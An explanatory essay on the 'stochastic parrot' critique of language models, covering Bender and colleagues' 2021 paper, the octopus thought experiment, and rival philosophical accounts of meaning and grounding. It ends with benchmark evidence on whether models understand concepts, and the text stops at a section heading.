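# The Stochastic Parrot Critique of Language Models, and What Performance Gaps Between Languages Show About It

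## What does it mean to call a language model a stochastic parrot?

"Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The name comes from a 2021 conference paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which used it for a system that joins word forms by probability, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means random in the statistical sense, as when a draw follows known odds, and to parrot means to repeat something without understanding it. The linguist Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, both of the University of Washington, wrote the paper with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google.

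The phrase "stochastic parrot" now stands for one side of a dispute over whether language models understand anything. Critics on that side point out that a model asked the same question in English and Swahili often gives a worse, or just different, answer in Swahili. They argue that if the model had learned the fact itself, and not merely some English sentences about it, the language of the question should make no difference. The strength of this argument depends on what the phrase means, and people have used it to make several separate claims. Bender and colleagues did not make the argument. They noted that mBERT, a Google model covering 104 languages, performs unevenly across them, but they were discussing who gets usable language technology and drew no conclusion about meaning.

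### How a language model works

Bender and colleagues define a language model by the task its makers train it on, which for chatbots is predicting how likely each possible token is to come next in a text. A token is a word or part of a word, which the program stores as a number. Given the text "The capital of France is", the program cuts it into tokens and looks up a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer recalculates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions, so the final vector at "is" depends on the whole phrase. From that vector the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.8 for "Paris" and 0.01 for "beautiful". It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. The word "stochastic"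 refers to this random draw. Researchers call the vectors in the middle layers the model's internal states, and much of the argument about understanding concerns what those states stand for, if anything.

The layers initially contain random numbers, called weights, so the predictions are worthless. Bender (2023) outlines the training loop for students in *ChatGP-why*. The program repeatedly predicts the next word of a real text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct token. If that token is "Paris", the penalty is about 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that was most prominent when the 2021 paper appeared, had 175 billion weights. Nobody enters facts by hand, so anything a model can recall without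 searching or reading a document (its parametric knowledge) must come from its weights. A model uses the same weights for every language in its training text, but the amount of text in each language varies widely. Only 7 percent of GPT-3's training data was in a language other than English.

Developers now add further stages of training. In one, people rate the model's outputs, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the weights so that the model produces more of what raters prefer. In another, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code with tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct attempt. Neither stage rewards the model for matching an existing text. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) emphasizes that next-token prediction is only one stage of training,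 and that "stochastic parrot" was coined to describe the product of that stage, when fine-tuning for particular tasks was just beginning. This rebuts the idea that a 2026 chatbot has only learned to continue web pages, but it doesn't settle whether the added training does more than improve the model's choice of text, since the model still takes in tokens and produces tokens.

### The passage of 2021, clause by clause

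Bender and colleagues explain the term by contrasting language models with people in conversation. People who talk to each other have something they want to convey, share some common ground and know that they share it, and keep track of what the other is thinking. Even someone reading a stranger's letter forms a rough idea of who wrote it and what that person takes for granted. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind.

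Intent is the simplest of these. Salvaggio (2026) explains it from personal experience in *🎯🦜*, a sentence-by-sentence reading of the passage. Salvaggio writes from a wish to tell readers something, whereas a model produces text in response to a prompt. A company can steer a model towards a style or topic, but Bender and colleagues reply in a footnote that steering is not intent. They propose telling the two apart by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output. This is an odd criterion for a state of mind, because it depends on contracts and institutions, and a company could meet it by accepting liability for a program that printed sentences at random.

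The denial of "any model of the world" matters most for the question of understanding, and it can be read in two ways. It may mean that the model has no internal states that represent things and relations (Paris, France, and the relation "capital of") and guide its answers across different wordings and new situations. Having such states is one workable definition of conceptual understanding, and researchers can look for them. Or it may mean that whatever states the model has lack grounding, the link between words and the things outside language that they refer to. Salvaggio leans towards this second reading, allowing that a model has a picture of a world but holding that the picture derives from how people talk. On this view, connecting the model to a live train timetable changes little, because the model still receives the state of the train as text. Someone can hold this view and still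 accept that the model has rich internal states. Disputes about parrots often stall when one side offers evidence of internal structure and the other replies that such structure does not amount to contact with the world.

Salvaggio finds the denial that a language model has any model of the reader's state of mind the hardest of the three to accept, and with reason. The industry tunes these systems for an imagined reader, partly by training them on human ratings. The denial was easier to defend in 2021, when the typical model had not been trained this way. Experiments could address whether such training produces a representation of what a reader believes or a set of habits that raters liked.

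Beyond saying that the three things are absent, Bender and colleagues say the text could not have rested on them, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine has no ability to do that. Salvaggio raises the obvious objection that much of what developers scrape from the internet is people sharing thoughts with listeners, but answers that the data preserve the wording of those exchanges and lose the intent behind them. Even then, the inference has a gap, because what a body of text contains is a different question from what a learner must build internally to predict that text well. Closing the gap requires an argument that form (spellings, sounds, word order) can never yield meaning, which Bender and colleagues take from earlier work.

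*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* says that the apparent coherence of a language model's output is "in the eye of the beholder". People cannot help interpreting fluent language as the expression of somebody's thoughts, and they do the same with machine text. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells the story of ELIZA, a 1966 program in which Joseph Weizenbaum used a few simple rules to turn a user's statements back into questions. "You hate me" would produce "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would lose the illusion. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. The case shows that feeling understood is very weak evidence of understanding, because people have the feeling whether or not the program understands them. The feeling also cannot show that a program lacks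 understanding, since readers would supply coherence to the text of a system that had it too.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of combination, "without any reference to meaning". "Haphazardly" is the weakest word in this definition, because probabilities that depend on everything earlier in a long text are not haphazard in any ordinary sense. The paper itself notes that newer models keep to a topic over whole paragraphs, which older ones could not do.

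The rest of the paper covers the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models, biased and undocumented training data, and research effort that the authors thought was misdirected. The paper became famous chiefly because Google connected it to firing Gebru, as Bender told Tech Brew in *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021).

### Five claims under one name

A person who calls a model "just a stochastic parrot" may mean any of at least five things, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

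The crudest reading of the phrase is that language models chain words together by how often those words have followed one another. This does describe older n-gram models, which count short sequences, usually of five words or fewer, and predict the next word from the counts. Bender and colleagues mention one with 1.8 trillion entries. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, so any such table is missing nearly all of them, and a table of counts for passages of several hundred words would be unworkable. A modern model assigns sensible probabilities to passages nobody has ever written, which it can do only because its layers apply what they learned from one text to other, different texts. The frequency claim is therefore false as an account of how modern models work. Bender and colleagues did not quite make that claim, since they distinguish n-gram models from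 newer ones, though their talk of stitching language together suggests it. It is true that a model's only task in the first stage of training is to predict tokens, but that task does not determine how the model makes its predictions.

Another claim is that language models' competence is brittle, because their right answers depend on surface cues and they will fail when those cues are removed. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) supports this with experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from test questions and scores fell. The claim is an empirical prediction that may hold for one model but not its successor, or for arithmetic but not grammar, so nobody can establish it once for all language models. In a public debate in March 2025, reported in Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pointed to progress from high-school mathematics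 to problems that no human can solve alone. Bender, his opponent, held that such performance may look like reasoning but really tests how closely a system models its training data. That is a serious worry when the test questions, or near copies of them, were in the data. But if the objection is applied to every success, even on problems without precedent, no result could count against the claim of brittleness, and so no failure could count as evidence for it.

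A third group of critics argues that however good a model's outputs are, the process that produces them is not reasoning or understanding. Whether evidence can test this claim depends on how precisely the critic defines the missing process. If understanding requires internal states that represent things in the world, or operations that apply one rule to any suitable object, researchers can look for these inside the model. If it is simply whatever people have and machines lack, no finding can test the claim. In a footnote to the encyclopedia article, Bender offers a version that sounds testable. Her "alternative hypothesis" to claims of reasoning is a mismatch between what the system does, which is to model the distribution of word forms, and what its testers take it to be doing. But a system could be doing both. For example, modelling the distribution of word forms on the last page of a detective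 story may require working out who committed the crime.

The fourth claim is that a model has no purposes and does not want to tell anyone anything, and so cannot mean what it produces. Part of this can be tested, because many systems now run a model in a loop with tools and a task to finish, and one can observe whether they keep working towards an end when they meet obstacles. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio reports moving away from the parrot description for such agentic systems. But philosophers can hold that this kind of persistence is still not intention. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* bases its conclusion on the premise that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, so a better score on any test would not weaken its argument. It also accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs.

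Finally, the phrase implies that nobody is accountable for the model's words. Salvaggio makes this half of his definition, and Bender and colleagues tie the risks of synthetic text to its entering conversations with no person or entity accountable for it. Testing a model can't show whether anyone is accountable, because that depends on people and institutions, and courts and legislatures could change it without changing the model. Accountability also neither requires understanding nor follows from it. A publisher is answerable for a table of logarithms, and a system that understood everything might still be answerable to no one.

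A performance gap between languages can be evidence about a model's brittleness, and about its internal process if the critic has specified what that process should be. It can't show whether the model is accountable for its words or has the right kind of goals. A critic who uses "parrot" to mean that the model takes no responsibility for its words would therefore have no reason to change their mind if the gap closed.

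### Hypothesis, description or warning?

Bender's later explanations of the phrase do not all treat it as the same kind of statement. The fullest is in an October 2024 interview, published the following August in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). Bender says there that the purpose was to "make vivid" that these systems handle only the form side of language. She would now emphasize the verb "to parrot", since actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind. She answers the objection that models produce new sentences by saying that "stochastic" was meant to convey that the system parrots things back, but not verbatim. She also denies that the phrase insults a model. She says it means that the model has no inner life, "which is true", and so it is "just a description".

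However, a description still needs evidence, because it can be wrong. "No inner life" is also a stronger claim than "no reference to meaning", because a system might have states that stand for things without having any experience. When Bender discusses evidence, she places the burden of proof on those who say language models understand. At the 2025 debate, she called that an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence and open data. This is a reasonable policy for deciding whom to believe, but it isn't by itself a reason to think that language models don't understand.

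Some of Bender's remarks seem to make predictions. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, which The Student Life covered in *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared consulting one to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock replies regardless of the question. As a claim about success rates, this is false. Blind guessing on a four-option test earns 25 percent, and language models do far better than that on a great many tests. A more charitable reading is that nothing in the process selects for truth, so a true output is a by-product of a likely one. That would be a more modest claim about the process, since a by-product can be very reliable.

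The paper's history is the best reason to read the phrase as a warning. In the same interview, Bender recalls that she and her co-authors felt this section of the paper was risky, because in late 2020 most people used language models as components of larger systems. A transcription program, for instance, would use one to choose among candidate wordings, and the information came from the speaker. They worried that if people began to publish generated text by itself, readers would take it for the words of someone accountable. That forecast has come true on an enormous scale, and it did not depend on a theory of understanding. Bender and Inie (2026) give related advice in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, where they recommend wording that credits people, not systems, with agency.

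In a June 2026 interview with IEEE Spectrum, which AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* summarises, Bender also said that the phrase had only ever referred to large language models that generate synthetic text, not to all AI. Mitchell drew a similar line in a 2026 post, excluding the larger AI systems that engineers build around a language model. The phrase has served as all three, and the warning to readers is the best supported. People who quote the description as settled fact tend to overlook that it contains a hypothesis about what goes on inside the machine.

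A retort nearly as well known as the phrase is that people are stochastic parrots too. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Robert Farrow, one of the interviewers in *Unsafe AI for Education*, repeated a milder version from a philosophy professor, who had joked that he too thinks one word after the next. As a linguist, Bender replies that people using a language they know always encounter form and meaning together and immediately guess what the speaker was trying to convey, while a model's training data are sequences of letters. She also objects on moral grounds that Altman belittles what it is to be human in order to make bigger claims for his systems. Bender (2026), in the February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, likewise raises the question of how one knows that the speaker is not a stochastic parrot, then turns straight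 to definitions of dehumanization.

The moral answer may be a fair comment on Altman's motives, but it has no bearing on whether the comparison is accurate. The retort can also be made more carefully, without belittling anyone. People, too, produce one word after another using patterns learned from other people's speech, and they plainly understand, so producing words this way can't be enough to rule out understanding. The critic has to name something else that disqualifies the machine. Bender does this in her first answer, when she says that people have access to meaning while models have only form. Her objection then depends on whether a learner that starts with only form can ever get to meaning. She and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that it can't, using a thought experiment about an octopus.

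## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, whatever its size or design. They call this conclusion a priori, meaning that it follows from what meaning is and what a language model learns from, and doesn't depend on testing any model. The 2021 paper's phrase "without any reference to meaning" rests on this argument.

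### The argument in four steps

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. A communicative intent is what someone wants to achieve by using a form, such as passing on a fact, getting a window opened or being sociable. Intents are about something outside language, which can be a physical object like a window, but also a bank account or an imaginary world. Meaning is the relation between form and intent, written as a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. This requires more than internal states that represent things, because it also involves a speaker's purpose.

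An expression's conventional meaning stays the same across all its uses, while the speaker's intent is what they want to convey by using it. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you know from English that "Napoleon" refers to the French emperor, but you have to guess that the photographer wants your hand inside your coat. Bender and Koller think that neither the conventional meaning nor the intent can be learned from text alone.

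1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. A learner can acquire that relation only if its training data carry enough information about both sides of it.
3. A language model's training data consist of form alone.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. A text about coconuts might carry a good deal of information about them, even though the coconuts themselves are not in it. Bender and Koller support this step mainly with thought experiments.

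### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

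While A chats about daily life, O can keep up the conversation, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and couldn't build the catapult. But it has noticed that these words appear in much the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" O sends the same reply, and A may well be satisfied, because she has supplied all the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on turning them into a weapon. O has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller write that this would expose the octopus, if A survived long enough to notice.

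So the octopus should be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and it should fail when someone needs practical help with something new. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Their prediction has held up poorly against later models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observed that models by then often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and in their version of the story the castaways may never notice the switch. A defender could say that those models were trained on plenty of text about bears and sticks, so the emergency wasn't new to them, but that is hard to reconcile with Bender and Koller's insistence that the amount of text makes no difference.

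They also argue that people keep having new things to say, so if O didn't grasp meaning, it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system that doesn't grasp meaning must be a giant lookup table, and modern models don't work that way.

The evidence from children is weaker still. Dutch children who watch German television don't pick up German from it, and infants learning English can learn to distinguish Mandarin sounds through contact with a live speaker but not through a broadcast. But television also shows pictures, so these children had more than form and still didn't learn. The studies suggest that young children need interaction, but they don't show that every possible learner does.

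### Two older arguments

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook for matching the symbols by shape. He knows no Chinese, but his written answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument doesn't depend on any failure of performance, unlike the octopus argument, in which the octopus is supposed to slip up eventually. It is also broader, because it applies to every program, however it was produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument's target as functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles rather than by what they are made of. Some critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, making the system a part of himself, and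 would still understand no Chinese. However, some process inside him might understand it without his knowing, since people are unaware of most of what their own brains do.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system itself and not just be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes. His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. The problem is the missing link between words and things, whether or not the system understands anything. Harnad proposed solving it by tying some symbols to sensory representations of objects and building the rest on those.

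### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Researchers have long disagreed about whether models can learn meaning from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject step 1. They hold that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its role in relation to other concepts, and that reference is one optional part of this role. For example, a country could make its postage stamps out of glass, make them too small to see, or track them entirely online, and we would still call them stamps. We know this without having inspected all possible stamps, because a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter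 gets delivered. When credit cards changed what counted as paying, the concept of a stamp changed too. Similarly, f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them, and people use it meaningfully without knowing what mass ultimately is.

Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach such relations because people's concepts shaped the text, just as gravity shaped the moon's movements, from which one can work out a theory of gravity. They also cite a 1980 result by Packard and colleagues that one can sometimes recover the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. This result also casts doubt on step 2, because it shows that a record can reveal its source even when it looks far too poor to do so. Piantadosi and Hill accept that whether text is such a record remains an empirical question.

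Some of their examples are terms that refer to nothing, such as "aphid-sized accordion". These don't count against Bender and Koller, who define meaning by intent rather than reference and allow for intents about hypothetical worlds. Bender and Koller answer the main point by saying that relations between words only weakly reflect meaning, and that knowing them wouldn't be enough to build a catapult.

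Coelho Mollo and Millière object more convincingly that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, and nothing inside a network determines which one fits our world. If we swapped "left" and "right" in everything ever written, the pattern of relations between words would stay the same, but each of the two words would stand for the opposite direction.

The best answer to this is that a learner who has the right network of relations between words needs only a few of those words tied to the world. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, GPT-3 saw a few colour words with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. It could then give good codes for other colour words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can closely align vectors learned from text with vectors that a separate model learned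 from images. This shows that text contains much of the structure of what people write about. It doesn't show that the text model's vectors were about anything before the alignment, because a researcher still has to bring the two sets together. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus story is most forceful for people who already assume that only causal or informational contact can tie a representation to the world.

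### Reference inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that speakers need any contact with a thing to refer to it. They describe Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. It says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which is false, because Gödel did. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. His word therefore refers to Peano, although the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. It refers to Peano because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would not refer to anyone, because their marks would lack that history. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".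 Philosophers call this view externalism.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply it to step 3. They argue that the text a model learns from is not bare form, because its words come with histories of use that can fix what they refer to even if the model has no access to those histories. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language only from text on a screen. If Izzy writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, most people would say he has referred to Peano. But they note that their question differs from Bender and Koller's. They ask whether a model's words refer to things, while Bender and Koller ask whether the model can learn the relation between words and things.

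The main objection to Mandelkern and Linzen concerns intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) quotes a condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Luke meets this condition, but perhaps a model doesn't. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, since small children successfully refer to things without any idea of what a speech community is. They leave open whether models can have even this minimal intention.

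Even if externalists are right about reference, that would do little to establish understanding, because Luke refers to Peano without having any substantive true beliefs about him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that inherited histories may connect a model's words to earlier human uses, but objects that externalism is incomplete, because a history of use doesn't show what happens inside the model, where conceptual understanding would have to be.

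### Training that answers to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière look inside the model. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: links from a representation to the thing it is about, to sensory and motor states, to other words, to what two speakers have in common, and to a database. They argue that only the first link solves Harnad's problem, because the others connect representations to more representations. Harnad's own solution therefore fails unless someone also explains how sensory representations come to be about anything.

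On their account, an internal state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state for that reason. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and natural selection preserved them because they do. The second condition makes error possible. A cell whose function is to detect edges is in error if it fires when there are none, but smoke can't be in error about fire because it has no function, even though it carries information about fire.

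They argue that chatbots can meet both conditions. A chatbot can meet the first because information about the world reaches it through the people who wrote its training text, much as most of us know about enriched uranium only from others. It can meet the second through training on human ratings. If raters mark answers partly for truth, the training tends to keep internal states that help the model produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They therefore reject step 3 for any model trained this way. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text could be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps predict the next move. The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), maintains that a model can meet both conditions without images or a body.

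Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that such a model is connected to the world only second-hand, through its human raters. He argues that this theory of representation is credible for animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, but loses its force for systems selected for good language. The objection is strong where raters can't check the facts, because a rater who prefers a confident falsehood rewards whatever made it sound right. It is weaker where the reward depends on running code, because the result doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, although a person did choose the test.

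Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim to have shown that models understand. They point out that the edge-detecting cells represent edges without understanding what an edge is. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding would then achieve if it succeeded. It would matter because, if a model has states with the job of tracking facts, it is wrong to say that the model works without any reference to meaning, even if it understands nothing.

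### Images, code and tool results

A simpler objection to step 3 is that a model can be trained on more than text. Bender and Koller accept this. They limit their argument to systems that learn only to predict strings, and say that form combined with photographs or records of interaction could conceivably teach meaning, to the extent that those data reflect people's intents.

Bender and Koller use two smaller thought experiments to show the limits of what they think a model can learn from its training data. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what a program does when it runs, and someone then asks it to run one. In the other, a model learns from English text and a large set of photographs that aren't linked to the text, and someone asks how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous because the training data lack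 what the tests require.

Developers have since supplied much of what was missing by training models on captioned images and on the results of running code. Step 3 is therefore false of these models, and the octopus argument as it stands doesn't apply to them.

Text alone may contain more than form in Bender and Koller's sense. They concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from the unit tests in GitHub code, which state what a program should output for a given input. They add that the learner's developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret unit tests. This seems unnecessary, since a model that has to predict the expected output will do better if it works out what the program computes. Ordinary prose contains similar material, such as worked sums and reports of what happened when somebody tried something.

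Searle argued that a computer would not understand language even if it were put in a robot body. The man in the Chinese room might, without knowing it, be receiving some of his symbols from a television camera and sending out others that move the robot's legs, but he would still only be matching shapes. If Searle is right, Bender and Koller's remedy of supplying meaning through photographs and interaction would not work either, and the trouble with language models was never that they learned only from text. So a critic who turns to the Chinese room when the octopus argument fails can't still blame the training data.

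Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that cameras are enough, though for a different reason. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would have rich links between words, sights and movements, but it would have dealt only with recordings. Steering a robot doesn't help a language model either if the robot's successes and failures never affect the model's training. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post about the published paper, they find newer robot models more interesting because training them combines perception, action and success. The same test applies to tool results, which usually reach a model as more text. If training rewards the model for using these results to complete a task, it can favor internal states that track what the tool reports.

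### What different languages could add

The octopus argument doesn't depend on the language of the text. If steps 1 to 3 hold for English, they hold for Swahili, and a model that learns only from text learns meaning in neither. Suppose the octopus overhears ten thousand hours of English on one cable and ten hours of Swahili on another. It will mimic English far better, but on Bender and Koller's view it won't understand English any better. With ten thousand hours of each, the gap in mimicry might disappear, but on their view the octopus still wouldn't understand either language.

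In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, he answers questions in both English and Chinese from inside the room. To people outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands only the English ones. Anyone persuaded by this argument therefore can't treat the absence of a performance gap between languages as a sign of understanding.

Bender and Koller also considered the translation programs that researchers had begun to build using separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to match them up. They admitted that if these programs became as accurate as ones trained on human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that accurate translation might not require understanding. As long as they can give that reply, no level of performance across languages could refute their argument.

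A performance gap between languages can't make the argument sound either, if one of its steps is false. If text can teach the role of a concept, a model may learn a lot about the role of "coconut" from a large amount of English and only a little from a small amount of Swahili. If words inherit their reference, Luke can refer to Peano even in a language he speaks badly. A low score in Swahili might still count against a model's understanding, but a critic would have to give a separate reason why. Performance can test only one part of the octopus story, the prediction that a learner with only form will fail at unfamiliar practical problems. That test requires problems unlike those in the training data, and translating a familiar question into Swahili doesn't produce one.

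## Which tests can tell recombined patterns from understanding?

No set of correct answers, however large, proves by itself that a system understands anything. The philosopher Ned Block argued this in 1981 with an imaginary machine that contains little more than a table of every sensible conversation that fits into an hour, all written by its programmers. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the next line. It could reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, but the programmers would have done all the thinking behind its replies. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a similar table in 1956. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers.

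Nobody could build this machine, because there are far too many possible conversations to store, just as there are too many long passages for a table of word counts, so the argument is weaker in practice than in principle. Suppose a tester asks for the sums of randomly chosen pairs of ten-digit numbers. There are about 10²⁰ such pairs, so a table with a trillion entries would cover one in a hundred million of them, and a system that gets a hundred of these sums right can't be looking them up. It might still be using a patchwork of shortcuts that works for ten digits and fails at thirty. Storage limits therefore rule out the pure lookup table but not recombination, a more serious alternative explanation in which a model rearranges patterns of word forms from its training data and has no internal state that stands for what the words are about.

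### What a useful test needs

A test can separate recombination from conceptual understanding only if the two would produce different results. Asking for the capital of France does not help, because either would produce the answer "Paris".

A test can better distinguish understanding from recombined patterns if the answer, and anything close to it, was absent from the training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so testers write new questions after a model's training has ended or generate them at random. Even then, a new question may closely resemble one in the training data.

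A tester can also change the surface of a problem and keep its structure. Someone who understands fractions can divide a field as well as a pizza, but a model that has only learned word patterns about pizza may fail on the field. Translating a question is one such change, though it brings its own complications. The change should not make the problem harder in some other way. If the new version also requires careful counting or an unfamiliar kind of diagram, a low score may only show that the model can't count or read the diagram. Good studies therefore test the extra skill separately.

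Researchers with access to a model's weights can also edit its internal states. If a state represents something and guides the model's answers, changing what it represents should change the answers in a specific, predictable way, which recombination gives no reason to expect.

Passing a well-designed test is usually more informative than failing it, because a pass rules out copying but a failure can have many causes. Several of the best-known results in this area are failures.

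### Physics concepts drawn as grids

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the parrot phenomenon directly in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*. Their test, PHYSICO, covers 52 concepts from high-school physics, such as gravity, buoyancy and inertia. In the easy part, a model reads a concept's Wikipedia definition with the name blanked out and picks the concept from four options. GPT-3.5 got 97.3 percent right and GPT-4 got 95.0 percent.

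The hard part shows the same concepts as before-and-after pairs of coloured grids. For gravity, a block near the top of the first grid might be at the bottom of the second. The model sees three such pairs and again chooses from four concepts. Annotators drew the grids for 400 of these questions themselves (the core set). They took another 200 (the associative set) from ARC, François Chollet's collection of abstract grid puzzles, and labelled each with the physical concept it brought to mind. Some models received the grids as images and others as rows of numbers.

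| | Core test set (%) | Associative set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, numbers | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4, numbers | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o, images | 45.2 | 36.5 |
| o1, images | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| o3-mini, numbers | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, numbers | 29.5 | 55.0 |
| People | 89.5 | 77.8 |

GPT-3.5 performed as recombination predicts, with nearly perfect scores when given the usual words and scores no better than chance on the core set without them. GPT-4o fits that prediction less well. It scored 45.2 percent on 200 questions, more than six standard errors above guessing, so it must have been getting some information from the grids. Yu and colleagues suggest that its training images may have included illustrations of physical concepts.

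They also tested whether the grid format caused the poor results. GPT-4o correctly described the objects, colours and positions in 86.7 percent of a sample of 60 grid pairs, so it could mostly identify what the grids showed. Extra training on grids didn't help Mistral or Llama-3, but these were small models that had started at chance, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

Another problem is that reading a moving square as "gravity" depends partly on the conventions of textbook diagrams, which the annotators and the human test-takers shared. In the associative set, the correct answer is whatever the annotators were reminded of. When people could reject all four options on a subset of these questions, they did so 10.4 percent of the time. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* attributes DeepSeek-R1's odd scores to its tendency to work out an exact rule for turning the first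 grid into the second. ARC puzzles have such rules, but the hand-drawn core grids typically don't, so R1 lost marks there for being too precise.

All these models date from January 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence about newer ones comes from later versions of ARC, which use unfamiliar puzzles without the physics. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. These entries were systems built for the competition, not ordinary chatbots. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in small two-dimensional games without giving it the rules or the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that the same model scored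 99.9 percent with a different setup.

A model can fail a test because of the setup rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. The model had failed before because it kept losing that reasoning, which someone who saw only the first result might have mistaken for an inability to understand the game.

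### Familiar tasks with altered rules

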